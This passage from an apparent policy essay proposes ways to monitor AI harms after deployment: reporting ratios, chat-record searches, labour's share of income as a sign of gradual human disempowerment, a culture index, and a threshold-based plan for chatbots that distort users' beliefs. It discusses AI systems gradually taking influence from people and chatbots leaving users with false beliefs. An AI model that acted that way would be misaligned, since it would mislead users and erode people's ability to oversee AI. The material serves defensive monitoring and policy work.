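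Drug-safety researchers partly get around this by comparing reports about one drug with reports about others. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention dependence, compared with 200 of 20,000 reports about all the others. The proportions are 4 per cent and 1 per cent, so the first chatbot has a reporting ratio of 4 and deserves a closer look. This works without a count of users, but it would miss a fault that every chatbot shared, because the ratio would stay close to 1.

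It is also poor at detecting a small increase in something common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks and strokes are so common that a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Bad decisions are far more common than heart attacks, so a small increase caused by AI would probably be even harder to notice.

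AI companies can search chat records for patterns before anyone suspects a problem, as *Who's in Charge?* did with Claude conversations. These records seldom show what users did after closing the chat. Trends can also mislead if the company changes the AI that rates the chats, because a stricter rater would flag more of them even if the chats themselves hadn't changed.

Companies also decide what to release. OpenAI has published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning, but Google had published no such figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that companies have limited incentives to share this kind of information and that governments should take the lead. It recommends that governments link different sources and connect the results to specific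 precautions. For example, volunteers could share their chat records and take yearly tests of judgement, which would show whether risky-looking conversations come before any real decline in judgement.

### Labour's share and other signs of influence

Labour's share of income is the proportion of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It is the closest thing to a ready-made indicator of gradual disempowerment, because the need for people's work is one of their main sources of influence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share for American businesses outside farming at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter the share was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

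Most of the decline in labour's share of US national income came before chatbots. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at 66.2 per cent in late 1960, and it had already dropped to between about 54 and 57 per cent for most of the period since 2010. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a November speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said the fall had been particularly steep over the past year. Barr attributed part of the long decline to changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital. For the rest, he listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. AI could be contributing, and anyone looking for disempowerment could easily see it in these numbers,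 but the share alone can't show how much of the decline is due to AI.

The figure also depends on the definition. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and notes that a falling share doesn't necessarily mean people earn less. Kulveit and colleagues, using another series, describe the American share as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. Someone who switched from one series to the other halfway through could mistake the difference in definition for a sharp fall in the share.

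A deeper problem is that the income workers lose mostly goes to other people, the owners of companies. Barr noted that the wealthiest tenth of American households hold nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2 per cent. So far, a falling labour share is better evidence that economic power is becoming concentrated than that humanity is losing it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that would distinguish the two, including AI's share of the economy (counted apart from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These would be hard to measure accurately. For example, a manager who approves an AI's recommendation in ten seconds will probably report having made the decision.

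For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index that combines four scores: how much popular culture people create, how much of its selection and distribution they control, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how varied the AI-made or AI-selected material is. The index is a weighted average, and each country would choose its own weights. An average can hide a fall in one score when another rises. Suppose the weights are equal and the four scores start at 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. If human creation then falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the variety of AI material rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the index stays at 0.675. Publishing the four scores separately would show both changes.

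None of these indicators measures whether people could regain lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but a low score shows only how much agency people have now. Testing whether they could recover it would require a practical trial, such as running the tax office with its AI switched off.

### A plan for diffuse epistemic harm

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For diffuse epistemic harm, the question could be how many of a chatbot's consumer conversations each quarter have severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* supplies a starting value. A test of the public would then check for effects outside the chats. The thresholds below are proposals, and a legislature might reasonably choose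 others.

| | Conversation records | Test of the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | Share of conversations with severe reality distortion potential | Share of factual claims that 4,000 adults judge correctly, with and without AI |
| **Starting value** | 0.076%, from Claude in December 2025; other providers would need their own | The first round would set it; say 70% without AI |
| **Threshold for review** | 0.114%, half as high again, for two quarters in a row | A fall of two points from the first round |
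| **Who must act** | The provider investigates and publishes its findings within 60 days | The national statistics office reports the fall; the AI regulator opens a review |

Both thresholds are relative to the first measurement, so the baseline can't shift. If the test compared each year only with the year before, accuracy could fall by one point a year for a decade without triggering a review.

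Chance is unlikely to cause many false alarms. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, a rate of 0.076 per cent means about 1,140 cases, with a margin of error of roughly 6 per cent, so random variation would almost never produce a 50 per cent rise. A change in the AI that rates the conversations could easily produce one, so the provider should keep a fixed set of conversations, with users' consent, and have each new rater score them again. For the public test, if individual scores typically vary by about ten points, samples of 4,000 would measure the change between two rounds to within about 0.4 points.

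Testing people both with and without AI matters because losing some skill may be acceptable if they do better with AI. If accuracy fell by two points without AI but rose by ten with it, many people would accept the loss, as they do with calculators. But they would depend more on the tool, and the regulator would want to know what happens when the tool is wrong.

Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. The provider clearly meets all three criteria, because only it can search the conversations and change the model. But it has an interest in finding nothing, so the regulator should receive the results at the same time and be able to order an independent check. Current laws don't require this plan, so it would need new legislation or companies willing to volunteer.

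A review would begin by separating the rate of harm from the amount of use, as Mengesha and colleagues do. They call a trend "escalating" if both are rising, which would justify pressing the provider to change the model. If the rate is rising but fewer people are exposed, the trend is "concentrating", and it makes more sense to protect the remaining users. If the rate is falling while use grows, they call the trend "mitigating" and advise continued monitoring in case the safeguards fail. Sometimes the data will be too poor to classify the trend. The regulator should then collect better data rather than assume the risk is low.

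The two measures may also diverge. If risky conversations become more common while the public's accuracy holds steady, people may just be bringing more personal problems to chatbots. If accuracy falls while the rate of risky conversations stays flat, the cause may be unrelated to AI, or it may be a kind of AI influence that the raters don't recognise. The regulator could then compare heavy users with light users, and places that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, before deciding whether to require product changes.
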